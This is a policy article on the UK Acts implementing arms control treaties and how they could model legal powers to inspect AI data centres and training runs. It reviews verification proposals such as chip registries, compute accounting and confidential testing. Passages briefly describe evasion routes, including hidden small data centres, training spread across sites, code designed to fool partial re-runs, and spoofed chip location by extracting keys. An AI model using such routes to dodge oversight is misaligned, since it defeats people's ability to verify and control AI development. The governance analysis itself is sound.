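# UK Acts implementing chemical, biological and nuclear treaties as models for AI inspection powers

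## Why treaty inspectors need an Act of Parliament

Several arms control treaties allow foreign inspectors to examine activities at factories, laboratories and nuclear plants, many of them privately owned. In Britain, these inspections require an implementing Act, which is an Act of Parliament that gives a treaty's obligations force in UK law. Four such Acts cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the materials for making them: the Biological Weapons Act 1974, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, the Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998 and the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018.

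Advocates of an international agreement on advanced AI often cite arms control as a precedent, and these Acts implement arms control treaties in British law. No treaty yet provides for inspections of data centres or the offices of companies that train AI models, though one might in future. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which Britain signed in 2024, relies on reports from its member states and on domestic oversight bodies. A British power to inspect AI facilities is therefore hypothetical, but the precedents for drafting one are unusually detailed.

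### Dualism and trespass

Under Britain's dualist system, a treaty creates obligations between states but does not change anyone's rights inside the country until Parliament legislates. This is because ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown holds without needing a statute. If a treaty could change domestic law by itself, ministers could rewrite the law by signing one.

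Since 2010 ministers have normally had to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification. Completing this process does not make the treaty domestic law. The House of Lords, then the highest court, applied this rule in 1989, when creditors of the insolvent International Tin Council tried to recover its debts from the states that had set it up by treaty. The Supreme Court restated the rule in 2017, when it decided whether ministers could start Britain's exit from the European Union without an Act.

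Inspectors also need an Act because anyone who enters private premises without the occupier's permission or legal authority commits trespass, even on government business. In the classic case, *Entick v Carrington*, the king's messengers broke into the writer John Entick's house in 1762 and took his papers under a warrant from a Secretary of State. In 1765 the court held that no law gave a Secretary of State the power to issue such a warrant, so the messengers were trespassers.

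If Britain ratified an AI treaty with inspection rights but passed no Act to implement it, the treaty would bind the British state but not the companies that run data centres. A company could turn inspectors away, even if they carried a letter from a minister, or ask a court for an injunction. British officials accompanying the inspectors would have no more right to enter. Britain would then be in breach of the treaty, because a gap in domestic law is no excuse under international law.

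Inspectors cannot always rely on a company's permission, although most companies would probably give it. Permission makes entry lawful only while it lasts, and an occupier can attach conditions to it and can generally withdraw it halfway through a visit. A firm with something to hide is the least likely to agree, and that is the firm the other treaty members care about most.

For these reasons, Britain tends to pass legislation before ratifying a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Act became law in April 1996, and Britain ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention the following month.

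### The four Acts

Treaty inspection mostly begins with companies reporting to a national authority, the domestic body that collects this information, hosts inspectors and deals with the treaty organisation. The national authority uses the reports to compile a declaration, the list of sites, materials or activities that the state must send to the treaty organisation. A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site to check that the declaration is true. A challenge inspection is one that another state demands because it suspects a breach, and it may take place at an undeclared site. Officials of the host state accompany the inspectors on site as an in-country escort.

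Inspectors most need statutory power for challenge inspections, which can take them to an undeclared warehouse whose owner may never have heard of the treaty. The operator of a declared chemical plant, by contrast, has filled in forms for years and expects a visit.

British law can make inspectors' entry lawful in two ways. The Secretary of State can issue an authorisation, a document that makes one particular inspection lawful and names the area and the inspectors. Alternatively, a statute can give inspectors a standing right of entry, so they don't need a minister's signature for each visit. The four Acts use these methods as follows.

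| Act and treaty | What it bans | Who inspects | Where the right of entry lies | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Act 1974 (Biological Weapons Convention, 1972) | Developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological agents and toxins without a peaceful justification, and weapons for delivering them | No international body; British police can investigate | A search warrant from a court, for domestic investigators only | Yes, as a criminal law |
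| Chemical Weapons Act 1996 (Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993) | Using, developing, producing, possessing or transferring chemical weapons | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | An authorisation for the particular inspection | Yes |
| Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998 (Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996) | Causing a nuclear explosion | Inspectors from the test ban treaty's own organisation | An authorisation for the particular inspection | No |
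| Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 (Britain's safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency) | Nothing directly; ministers gain power to make regulations on civil nuclear material | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | Standing rights in other Acts: those of 1978 and 2000 for the IAEA, the Energy Act 2013 for the ONR | Yes |

Safeguards, in the last row, are the accounting, reporting and inspection that show nuclear material stays in civil use.

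Despite their titles, three of the four Acts do not provide the powers that international inspectors use to enter British sites. The 1974 Act admits no international inspectors because the Biological Weapons Convention created no organisation to send them. The 1998 Act has "inspections" in its name and a full set of inspection clauses, but ministers have never brought its operative provisions into force. IAEA inspectors enter British sites under the Nuclear Safeguards and Electricity (Finance) Act 1978 and the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000, not the 2018 Act. Parliament passed the 2018 Act because Britain was leaving Euratom, the European nuclear community whose rules had supplied most of the British safeguards system, and needed domestic regulations and a domestic regulator in their place.

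The Chemical Weapons Act is therefore the only one of the four that both gives international inspectors a right of entry and is in use. In practice, anyone who cites "the British arms control Acts" as a model for AI inspection is citing that Act and the two older nuclear ones.

### The 1991 template

Before using this authorisation for chemical weapons, the UK Parliament included it in the *Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991*, a short statute for the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed that treaty in Paris in November 1990 to limit tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and similar equipment, and its members checked on one another by sending their own inspectors.

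Section 2 of the 1991 Act lets the Secretary of State issue an authorisation that describes the area and names the inspectors. Within that area, the inspectors have the rights of "access, entry and unobstructed inspection" that the treaty's inspection protocol confers. The 1996 and 1998 Acts keep this mechanism and much of its wording, but each refers to its own treaty's inspection rules. The 1996 Act also extends the mechanism from challenge inspections to routine ones.

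In the 1991 Act, Parliament gave legal effect to the inspectors' powers already in the protocol instead of writing a new list that might not match the treaty. It printed the relevant parts of the protocol in a schedule so that occupiers could look them up. The drawback is that the Act can be no clearer than the treaty. If an AI agreement left it vague whether inspectors could examine model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model), an Act modelled on the 1991 one would be equally vague.

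The omissions in the 1991 Act also illustrate dualism. The Act provides a right of entry only for challenge inspections, although the treaty also provided for inspections of declared sites. On Crown land, its powers apply only where someone holds a private right to occupy. The most likely explanation is that the declared sites were military, and the government needs no statute to let inspectors into its own sites. Parliament legislated only for land where someone other than the state could object. On that reasoning, a treaty that covered only government computing facilities might need very little legislation on entry, while one that covered commercial data centres would need a good deal.

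A "specified area" could cover up to 65 square kilometres, with no two points more than 16 kilometres apart, and a team of up to nine inspectors could split into three groups to search it. These limits suit a search for tanks. As a modest protection, occupiers of premises inside the area could require a member of the escort team to show them a copy of the authorisation.

The Act also strongly favours completing the inspection. Police officers may help if the head of the escort team asks, and may use reasonable force. Anyone who wilfully obstructs the inspectors or their escorts faces a fine of up to level 3 on the standard scale, which is £1,000 in England and Wales. No court may consider whether the authorisation is valid until the inspection is over. But the government keeps some discretion. The Secretary of State can issue an authorisation only once the government has granted the other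 state's request, and even then the Act says "may", so issuing it is optional. A minister who refused might put Britain in breach of the treaty, but would not breach any express duty in the Act.

Section 5 separately gives inspectors several diplomatic immunities, including protection from arrest and most lawsuits. Immunity would generally protect them if an occupier sued over an entry, but it would not make the entry lawful or oblige a security guard to open the gate. It also does not extend to the British escorts, so section 2 has to authorise them in their own right.

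The Act came into force on 17 July 1992, the day the treaty states began to apply the treaty provisionally. Russia withdrew from the treaty in 2023 and NATO's members then suspended it, so the Act now matters in practice mostly because later Acts took drafting from it.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for an international agreement on AI to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, on which the chairs of the other select committees sit. Burnham wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Under these principles, humans would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent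 experts would check that developers are managing those risks; and AI would serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The G20 summit will take place in Manchester in November 2027, according to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026).

The independent checks come nearest to inspection. In the Liaison Committee transcript *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham describes experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Experts invited by a company need no Act. Those from a British regulator would need ordinary domestic legislation, and those sent by a treaty body would need something like the Acts in the table. Burnham did not choose between these options when setting out the principles.

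The choice matters because invited experts work on the host's terms. In the same exchange, the Labour MP Liam Byrne told Burnham that the AI company Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about it (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

Byrne chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has examined the legal gap in more detail than any other Commons committee. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it found that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The government's AI Security Institute tests such models, but only with the developers' cooperation. The ten gaps the committee lists include no statutory powers to gain access to models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims and no power to halt deployment. The committee also wants a convention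 on AI safety, and has called for evidence on how Britain could help to secure one in 2027.

Two months earlier the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), had called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee was mainly concerned about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. It added in its announcement of the findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, and that Britain should seek to join international agreements on AI safety.

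Ministers have not committed to a bill. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Byrne in a letter on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). He sounded less keen at the Labour Party conference, where Breese reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that he declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. A technology lawyer cited by Breese thought the copyright argument overstated the law, since training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to a civil claim from the owners but is not banned. By early December, the government planned to seek international agreement first and bring in dedicated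 legislation afterwards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

None of these official statements proposes international inspectors. Burnham's four principles do not mention them, and neither do the Joint Committee's published summary of its recommendations or the business committee's list of gaps and remedies. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) describes the closest proposal, a September call from the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a body could do a lot of useful work without sending anyone into companies' premises.

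It makes sense to settle the agreement before the statute, since nobody can draft an implementing Act without a text to implement. But G20 summits usually produce political declarations, which are not legally binding. If the Manchester Compact takes that form, Britain could sign it without legislation, but it would give inspectors no right to enter anything. If the negotiators want binding inspection rights, Parliament would have to legislate before Britain could safely ratify. Even then, the business committee points out that most developers of the most advanced models are American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction, so a British Act would open only sites in Britain to inspectors. The stronger case for an Act is probably reciprocity, because a government that wants inspectors admitted to data centres in Texas or Guizhou will have to show that it can admit them to its own.

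## What an AI treaty would ask inspectors to check

The drafter of an AI inspection law has to start with the rights that the treaty gives inspectors. No treaty yet sets out such rights for AI, so the best guide is researchers' detailed proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections.

Most of the proposals regulate AI through the chips that train and run it. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Algorithms and data are much harder to track. Under a treaty of this kind, inspectors would probably check where the chips are, how many each site holds, what large computations the chips ran, whether any training run crossed an agreed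 limit, and whether a model passed the tests the treaty required.

Some checks need no British legislation. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods into those a state can use alone, those that depend on a state letting inspectors in, and those that depend on agreements about hardware. An Act mainly helps with the methods that need access, but it would often matter for the hardware methods too, because someone has to enter the building to install the equipment.

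### Where the chips are and how many there are

The simplest method, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), closely resembles nuclear safeguards. Each state reports its AI data centres and the chips in them to a central registry. Inspectors then visit to check that a random sample of the chips is present. If chips could leave and come back between visits, the inspectors also install cameras and control the perimeter. To do this work, they need to enter the server halls, identify individual chips, attach seals and return to check them.

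*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection above remote video inspection but describes it as more invasive. Engineers hope that chips will eventually report their own location. A chip can answer timed signals from servers around the world, and since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could make another machine answer in its place. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates the software version of this method as near-term and a tamper-resistant hardware version as still needing research. Ansari gives physical inspection the top rating, "currently deployable".

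Undeclared sites are much harder to detect. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with as many as 100,000 H100s.

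How much this matters depends on the treaty's limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to halt development until it can proceed safely. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². About 800 H100s running at half their theoretical speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month. A site of that size is far too small for satellites to pick out reliably, so inspectors would depend on whistleblowers, intelligence and sales records, and would need challenge inspections to follow up leads.

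The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries a similar draft, whose *Article X* covers challenge inspections. A majority of the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection. The accused state would then have 24 hours to give access, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No state would face more than 20 such inspections a year. If Britain joined a treaty like this, ministers would have a day to find out who occupied the site and make entry lawful.

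### What the chips did

Several proposals add "compute accounting", because counting chips does not show how they were used. The site logs what its chips did, and inspectors verify the log, then work out whether the unexplained chip time could conceal a banned training run.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm 7 million of those, the other 200,000 could supply about 3.6 × 10²³ operations at half speed. That is roughly a third of the draft treaty's limit, so the site passes. But three sites with 200,000 unconfirmed chip-hours each could together exceed the limit by sharing one training run. Scher and Thiergart see such distributed training as a significant problem, and think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

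Inspectors can test a training log by repeating part of the training it records. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model and records the data used between them. The inspectors repeat the calculation from one snapshot and see whether they arrive at the next. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) develops a commercial version for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model they cannot examine. The checker first compares digital fingerprints of the stored records to detect tampering, then repeats small blocks of the computation inside a protected part of a processor. A state could try more sophisticated cheating, such as designing its code and data to fool a partial re-run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting such tricks as an open research problem.

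Inspectors could also get evidence from network equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a cluster of chips and the outside world, without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. The method gives inspectors raw evidence about declared clusters but does not help them find undeclared ones. A cruder option is to restrict the links. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Such groups could run models to answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the restriction by looking at the wiring, without seeing the company's code.

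Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would also have to give written approval before any run above 10²² operations began, after officials had reviewed the code and data. The inspectors could not take storage devices or data away. The treaty's technical body could later order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. To implement this in Britain, Parliament would have to create a right of entry and make it an offence to start or continue a run without approval, which would give foreign inspectors a say over a company's ordinary business.

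The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored and says this limit should make large illegal runs infeasibly slow. That seems right for new models, since 16 H100s at half speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The margin is smaller for further training of existing models, because the limit there is 10²³ operations, which the same cluster could reach in about five months.

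### Whether a model passed its tests

To verify a test result, inspectors have to know that the company tested the same model it deployed. They also need a way to run the test without either side learning the other's secrets. The company wants to protect its model weights, and the inspectors may want to hide their questions, because a company that knew them could train its model to pass. Some questions, such as those that test knowledge of biological weapons, are also dangerous in themselves.

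"Confidential computing" addresses part of this problem by using a chip's security features to run agreed code on private data and release only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected one another's code and ran it on data that each kept private. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today for commercial models, but would not trust it to protect state secrets from a determined United States or China.

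The tests are another weakness. Scher and Thiergart call the science of evaluations immature and warn that many important properties of AI systems may stay hard to verify even with perfect security. Even if an Act ensured that a company ran the required test on the right model, inspectors might therefore learn little from the result.

Staff interviews can help with all five questions. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple and well supported by precedent, though their value depends on how loyal the people involved are and how well they lie. *Article X* would also cancel any contract term that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, and that too would need legislation in Britain.

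Put together, the five questions call for a wide range of powers, and entry is only one of them.

| Question | What the Act would have to allow | Could inspectors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Entry to declared sites, and to undeclared ones at short notice | Yes at declared sites; finding small hidden ones is unreliable |
| How many does a site hold? | Handling equipment, fixing seals and cameras, and returning to check them | Yes |
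| What large computations did they run? | Examining logs, fitting network taps and re-running samples in a trusted facility | Only partly, and not reliably against a determined state |
| Did a training run cross the limit? | Combining records from several sites, and stopping a run that lacks approval | Only partly, for the same reason |
| Did a model pass its tests? | Making the company run the inspectors' software, and questioning staff | Yes for many commercial models, within the limits of the tests |

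### How far access can replace technology

Scher and Thiergart think most of the verification methods they survey need years of research. But they conclude that states could probably verify many agreements very soon, because inspectors with more physical access can often do without the missing technology. For example, if chips can't yet securely report their location, inspectors can count them in person.

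They reach this conclusion while assuming that the inspected state is willing to spend billions of dollars on evading the rules. They also assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but on a global scale. Governments with that much will would presumably grant inspectors whatever access they needed. Without it, the main lesson is that less mature technology requires more intrusive powers. An Act passed in 2027 might need to allow resident inspectors and permanent cameras, while one passed a decade later could rely on devices.

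Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make the technical problem hard in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms rapidly increase what the same computing power can achieve. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover. On these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons.

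Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. The inspected state's equipment would produce a digital fingerprint of each computation as it happened. Later, the state would bring the underlying data to the neutral site, where the fingerprints would prove it genuine and agreed software would test it against the rules. Only the result would leave the building. The fingerprints would come from either the confidential computing already in some chips or new network hardware, which they think might take as little as several months to develop and deploy. Putting new features into the AI chips would take years.

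Ansari is more cautious about the timetable. The mechanisms that treaty verification most needs are the least developed of the 20 in Ansari's survey. Chips that securely count their own operations, for example, would take between 18 months and four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. By then, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in so few firms, which would make the approach harder. Ansari also points out that physical inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

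The agreement between the Scher and Thiergart report and the Oxford report is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small and Aaron Scher co-wrote both. Most of these ideas have also not been tested against a real opponent. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that some engineers are now working on the equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that enforcing export controls could provide a trial run before any treaty exists.

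### Who carries out inspections

Past treaties are a better guide to who should inspect. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analyses 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It uses a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden.

The two states inspected each other in 95% of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties. Under a 1987 missile treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. International institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties, compared with 4.9% in bilateral ones, probably because mutual inspection is harder to arrange among a hundred states than between two. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and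 seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other.

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) reports that institutions carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, although they account for only 21% of all the mechanisms. This fits the idea that an accusation carries more weight when a neutral body investigates it. But 13 is a small number, and mechanisms from the same treaty are hardly independent, so these figures describe past practice better than they predict what would work for AI.

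Britain has legislated for both arrangements, in the Acts of 1991 and 1996, so a drafter would have a precedent for whichever one the negotiators chose.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation that would combine features of existing ones. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with data that companies volunteered. It would inspect sites in response to anomalies or requests from member states, and would also visit the largest facilities routinely. Certain anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. An automatic trigger would achieve little if the implementing Act let ministers refuse an authorisation, as the 1991 Act does.

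Governments may not accept such thorough checks. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using weights they chose. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored only about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones. START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Wan and colleagues attribute such gaps more to the politics of the negotiations than to the danger of the weapons. They expect reporting duties and inspections triggered by particular events to be more feasible for AI than deep access to models and training data.

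### Which nuclear tools carry over

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. Krawec judged each by its technical complexity, the international cooperation it needs, who would be willing to use it and how soon they could start. The paper discusses three in detail.

A database of public information is the most feasible option. IAEA analysts use one that gathers news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day, and independent researchers could build a version for AI without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by AI companies gets a medium rating because it depends on their goodwill.

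Krawec gives hardware inventories a low rating because no central body has the power to demand them. Nuclear operators must list all the material at a site, and an AI equivalent would list the site's chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Compiling such a list is not especially difficult. The rating is therefore a poor argument against legislating, since an Act could create the power to demand inventories from sites in Britain. Inventories in other countries would still depend on a treaty and on those countries' own laws.

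### Where the arms control comparison is weakest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour the comparison but note some of its main problems, including that AI chips are general-purpose. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors may therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is much harder than identifying a substance.

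Existing treaties already deal with many dual-use materials, though. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. Inspectors of these materials mostly check whether an operator's activities match its declaration, and under a limit on training compute, AI inspectors would have a similarly factual question to answer. The objection remains strong against a treaty that banned dangerous capabilities themselves.

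Software also differs from uranium in that anyone who has it can copy it perfectly. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took slightly more computing than their draft would allow. Both models are already free to download, and no inspector can recall the copies. As algorithms improve, developers will also need less computing to reach a given level of ability.

The usual reply is that a copy of the weights does nothing without chips to run it. Inspectors who account for the chips can limit large-scale use and further training, even if they can't find every copy. This works fairly well for frontier models that need thousands of chips, but badly for models that are dangerous when run on a handful. A treaty would therefore have to take effect before models that are dangerous on so few chips became widely available.

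The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules date from 1997 and have largely held up, but AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. Negotiators could therefore keep numerical thresholds out of the main treaty text. In the draft from Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. A British Act could keep up by referring to the treaty's rules as amended, or by letting ministers update them in regulations. Parliament would lose some control either way, and under the first option an international official could change, with immediate effect, what a British company may lawfully do.

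Finally, inspectors may be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A treaty organisation could train inspectors and then lose them to the companies they inspect. However, much of the work does not require machine-learning experts. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which inspectors check that monitoring devices are correctly wired and installed, without examining the chips' internal circuits. The organisation would still need some highly paid specialists to judge test results and unusual training runs.

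### Objections to the treaty and objections to the Acts

Most of these difficulties are arguments against having a treaty, or against particular kinds of treaty. If hidden data centres are too easy to build, or the United States and China will never agree, Britain will have no treaty to implement. The same applies if an "IAEA for AI" is unworkable, a broader criticism that Krawec notes. None of these objections shows that the British Acts are poor models for whatever inspection rights governments do agree.

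The drafting objections are narrower. The Acts of 1991, 1996 and 1998 authorise particular inspections of particular places, but AI verification might involve monitoring equipment that stays in a building for years, or a training run that takes place in several countries at once. A cloud customer who has never visited the data centre might hold some of the evidence. The 1991 Act's wording fits a team counting chips in a server hall well, but it doesn't obviously let that team leave a network tap behind or make a company run a test on its model.

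Parliament could fix these gaps with better drafting, but only if the treaty is clear about what inspectors may do. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial barriers out of their analysis, but say these "may bind earlier than technical limits". The Acts are useful even without an AI treaty, because a domestic regulator would need many of the same powers to inspect a British data centre.

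## Writing the ban: the Biological Weapons Act 1974

Inspectors check whether someone has broken a rule, so the drafter of an implementing Act has to write the rule before the right of entry. The *Biological Weapons Act 1974* is the simplest British example. It is a short criminal statute with a search power but no provisions for international inspectors, so it is a useful model for drafting an offence but a poor one for giving inspectors a right of entry.

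### What the Act provides

Section 1 makes it an offence to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of a type and in a quantity" that no peaceful purpose can justify. Peaceful purposes include preventing disease and protecting people against attack. The section also bans weapons and equipment designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

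The reference to quantity matters because possessing the same organism can be lawful or criminal depending on the amount. A laboratory could easily justify a few vials of anthrax bacteria for vaccine research, but would probably struggle to justify several hundred litres. The 1974 Act contains no list of banned organisms, and it covers a toxin "whatever its origin or method of production", so Parliament has not had to rewrite the definition for genetic engineering. The definition would also cover viruses designed with AI. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the chair of a working group on the Biological Weapons Convention raised such viruses as a new security problem in August 2026.

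Under section 2, a prosecution in England and Wales needs the consent of the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser. Private citizens can start prosecutions there, so without this requirement a campaigner who thought a laboratory's stocks were too large could try to put its scientists on trial. An AI offence with a similarly open definition would need the same protection against prosecutions by campaigners and commercial rivals. But the Attorney General is a member of the government and could block a case against a company whose investment ministers wanted.

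Section 3 covers company officers. If a company commits the offence with a director's "consent and connivance", or because of a director's negligence, the director is guilty too. In principle, a negligent director could receive a life sentence. At an AI company, where a few executives approve the largest training runs, such a clause would give those executives a personal reason to comply. But it would be harsh if they could not tell in advance which runs were illegal.

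Section 4 lets a magistrate grant a search warrant on reasonable suspicion that someone has committed the offence or is about to. The police can then enter by force, search people and premises, take samples, and seize documents and equipment. The warrant can name other people to accompany and assist them. A magistrate could perhaps name a foreign scientist, but the scientist would be helping the police investigate a crime and would have no separate right to inspect.

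Treaty inspectors usually visit sites that nobody suspects. Section 4 is useless for such visits, because a magistrate cannot grant a warrant just to confirm that a company's paperwork is accurate. (The later Acts also provide for warrants, but alongside other powers of entry.)

Parliament had no reason to go further in 1974, since the Convention has no inspection system. A member state that suspects a breach can ask to consult the other members, as Cuba did in 1997, or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Members also exchange information about their laboratories, but not all do so reliably.

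### Why the Convention still has no inspectors

Negotiators spent six and a half years trying to add inspections. By 2001 their chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. The protocol would have required states to declare their most relevant sites. A small international organisation would have visited some of them at random, made further visits to clear up doubts about declarations, and investigated suspected breaches. Britain would then have needed a statute that let the organisation's staff in.

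On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol and said that no amendment could make it acceptable. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), delivered by the American negotiator Donald Mahley, gives several reasons. The main one is that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

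Mahley argued that relatively few plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and that those plants are recognisable, because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. Almost any sizeable biological facility, by contrast, could be diverted to weapons work. He estimated that the United States had thousands or tens of thousands of potentially relevant sites, and the number kept changing. The protocol would have covered an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of that selection. Most visits would also have taken place in the countries least likely to have a weapons programme.

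The United States also feared for its biodefence research and its companies' secrets. A visitor could learn a lot about a drug company's costs from the layout of its production line. If the company hid things from visitors, as the protocol allowed, rivals or hostile governments could present that as evidence of guilt.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) answered the statement point by point in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. Of the roughly 55 states in the negotiations, more than 50 had supported using Tóth's text as the basis for agreement. National surveys suggested that each European country would have to declare only tens of sites. Italy estimated 40, and the five Nordic countries together expected 50. The chemical treaty also exempts some capable plants from declaration, namely those that could make a listed chemical but don't. And the United States had successfully argued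 for fewer biodefence and production sites to be declared before it complained that the declarations would be incomplete.

Mahley counted every site that could be misused, while Pearson and colleagues counted the sites that mattered most. Mahley also asked whether inspections would catch a determined cheat, whereas Pearson and colleagues asked whether the protocol would be better than the Convention alone. It probably would have been, but that does not show it would have caught a secret programme. Even with American support, the protocol might have failed, because some states wanted existing export control groups dissolved in return for accepting it.

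Mahley's contrast is more useful for AI than his conclusion. A frontier data centre, like a chemical plant, is large, expensive and hard to disguise, whereas a cluster of a hundred chips is more like a biology laboratory. The American objection will therefore become stronger as training gets cheaper.

In November 2001 the United States proposed that every member state should instead pass strict criminal laws and oversee the security of dangerous organisms, as Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002) recount in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. Criminal laws are useful against terrorists and rogue scientists, but much less useful against a government that runs its own weapons programme, because that government also controls the police.

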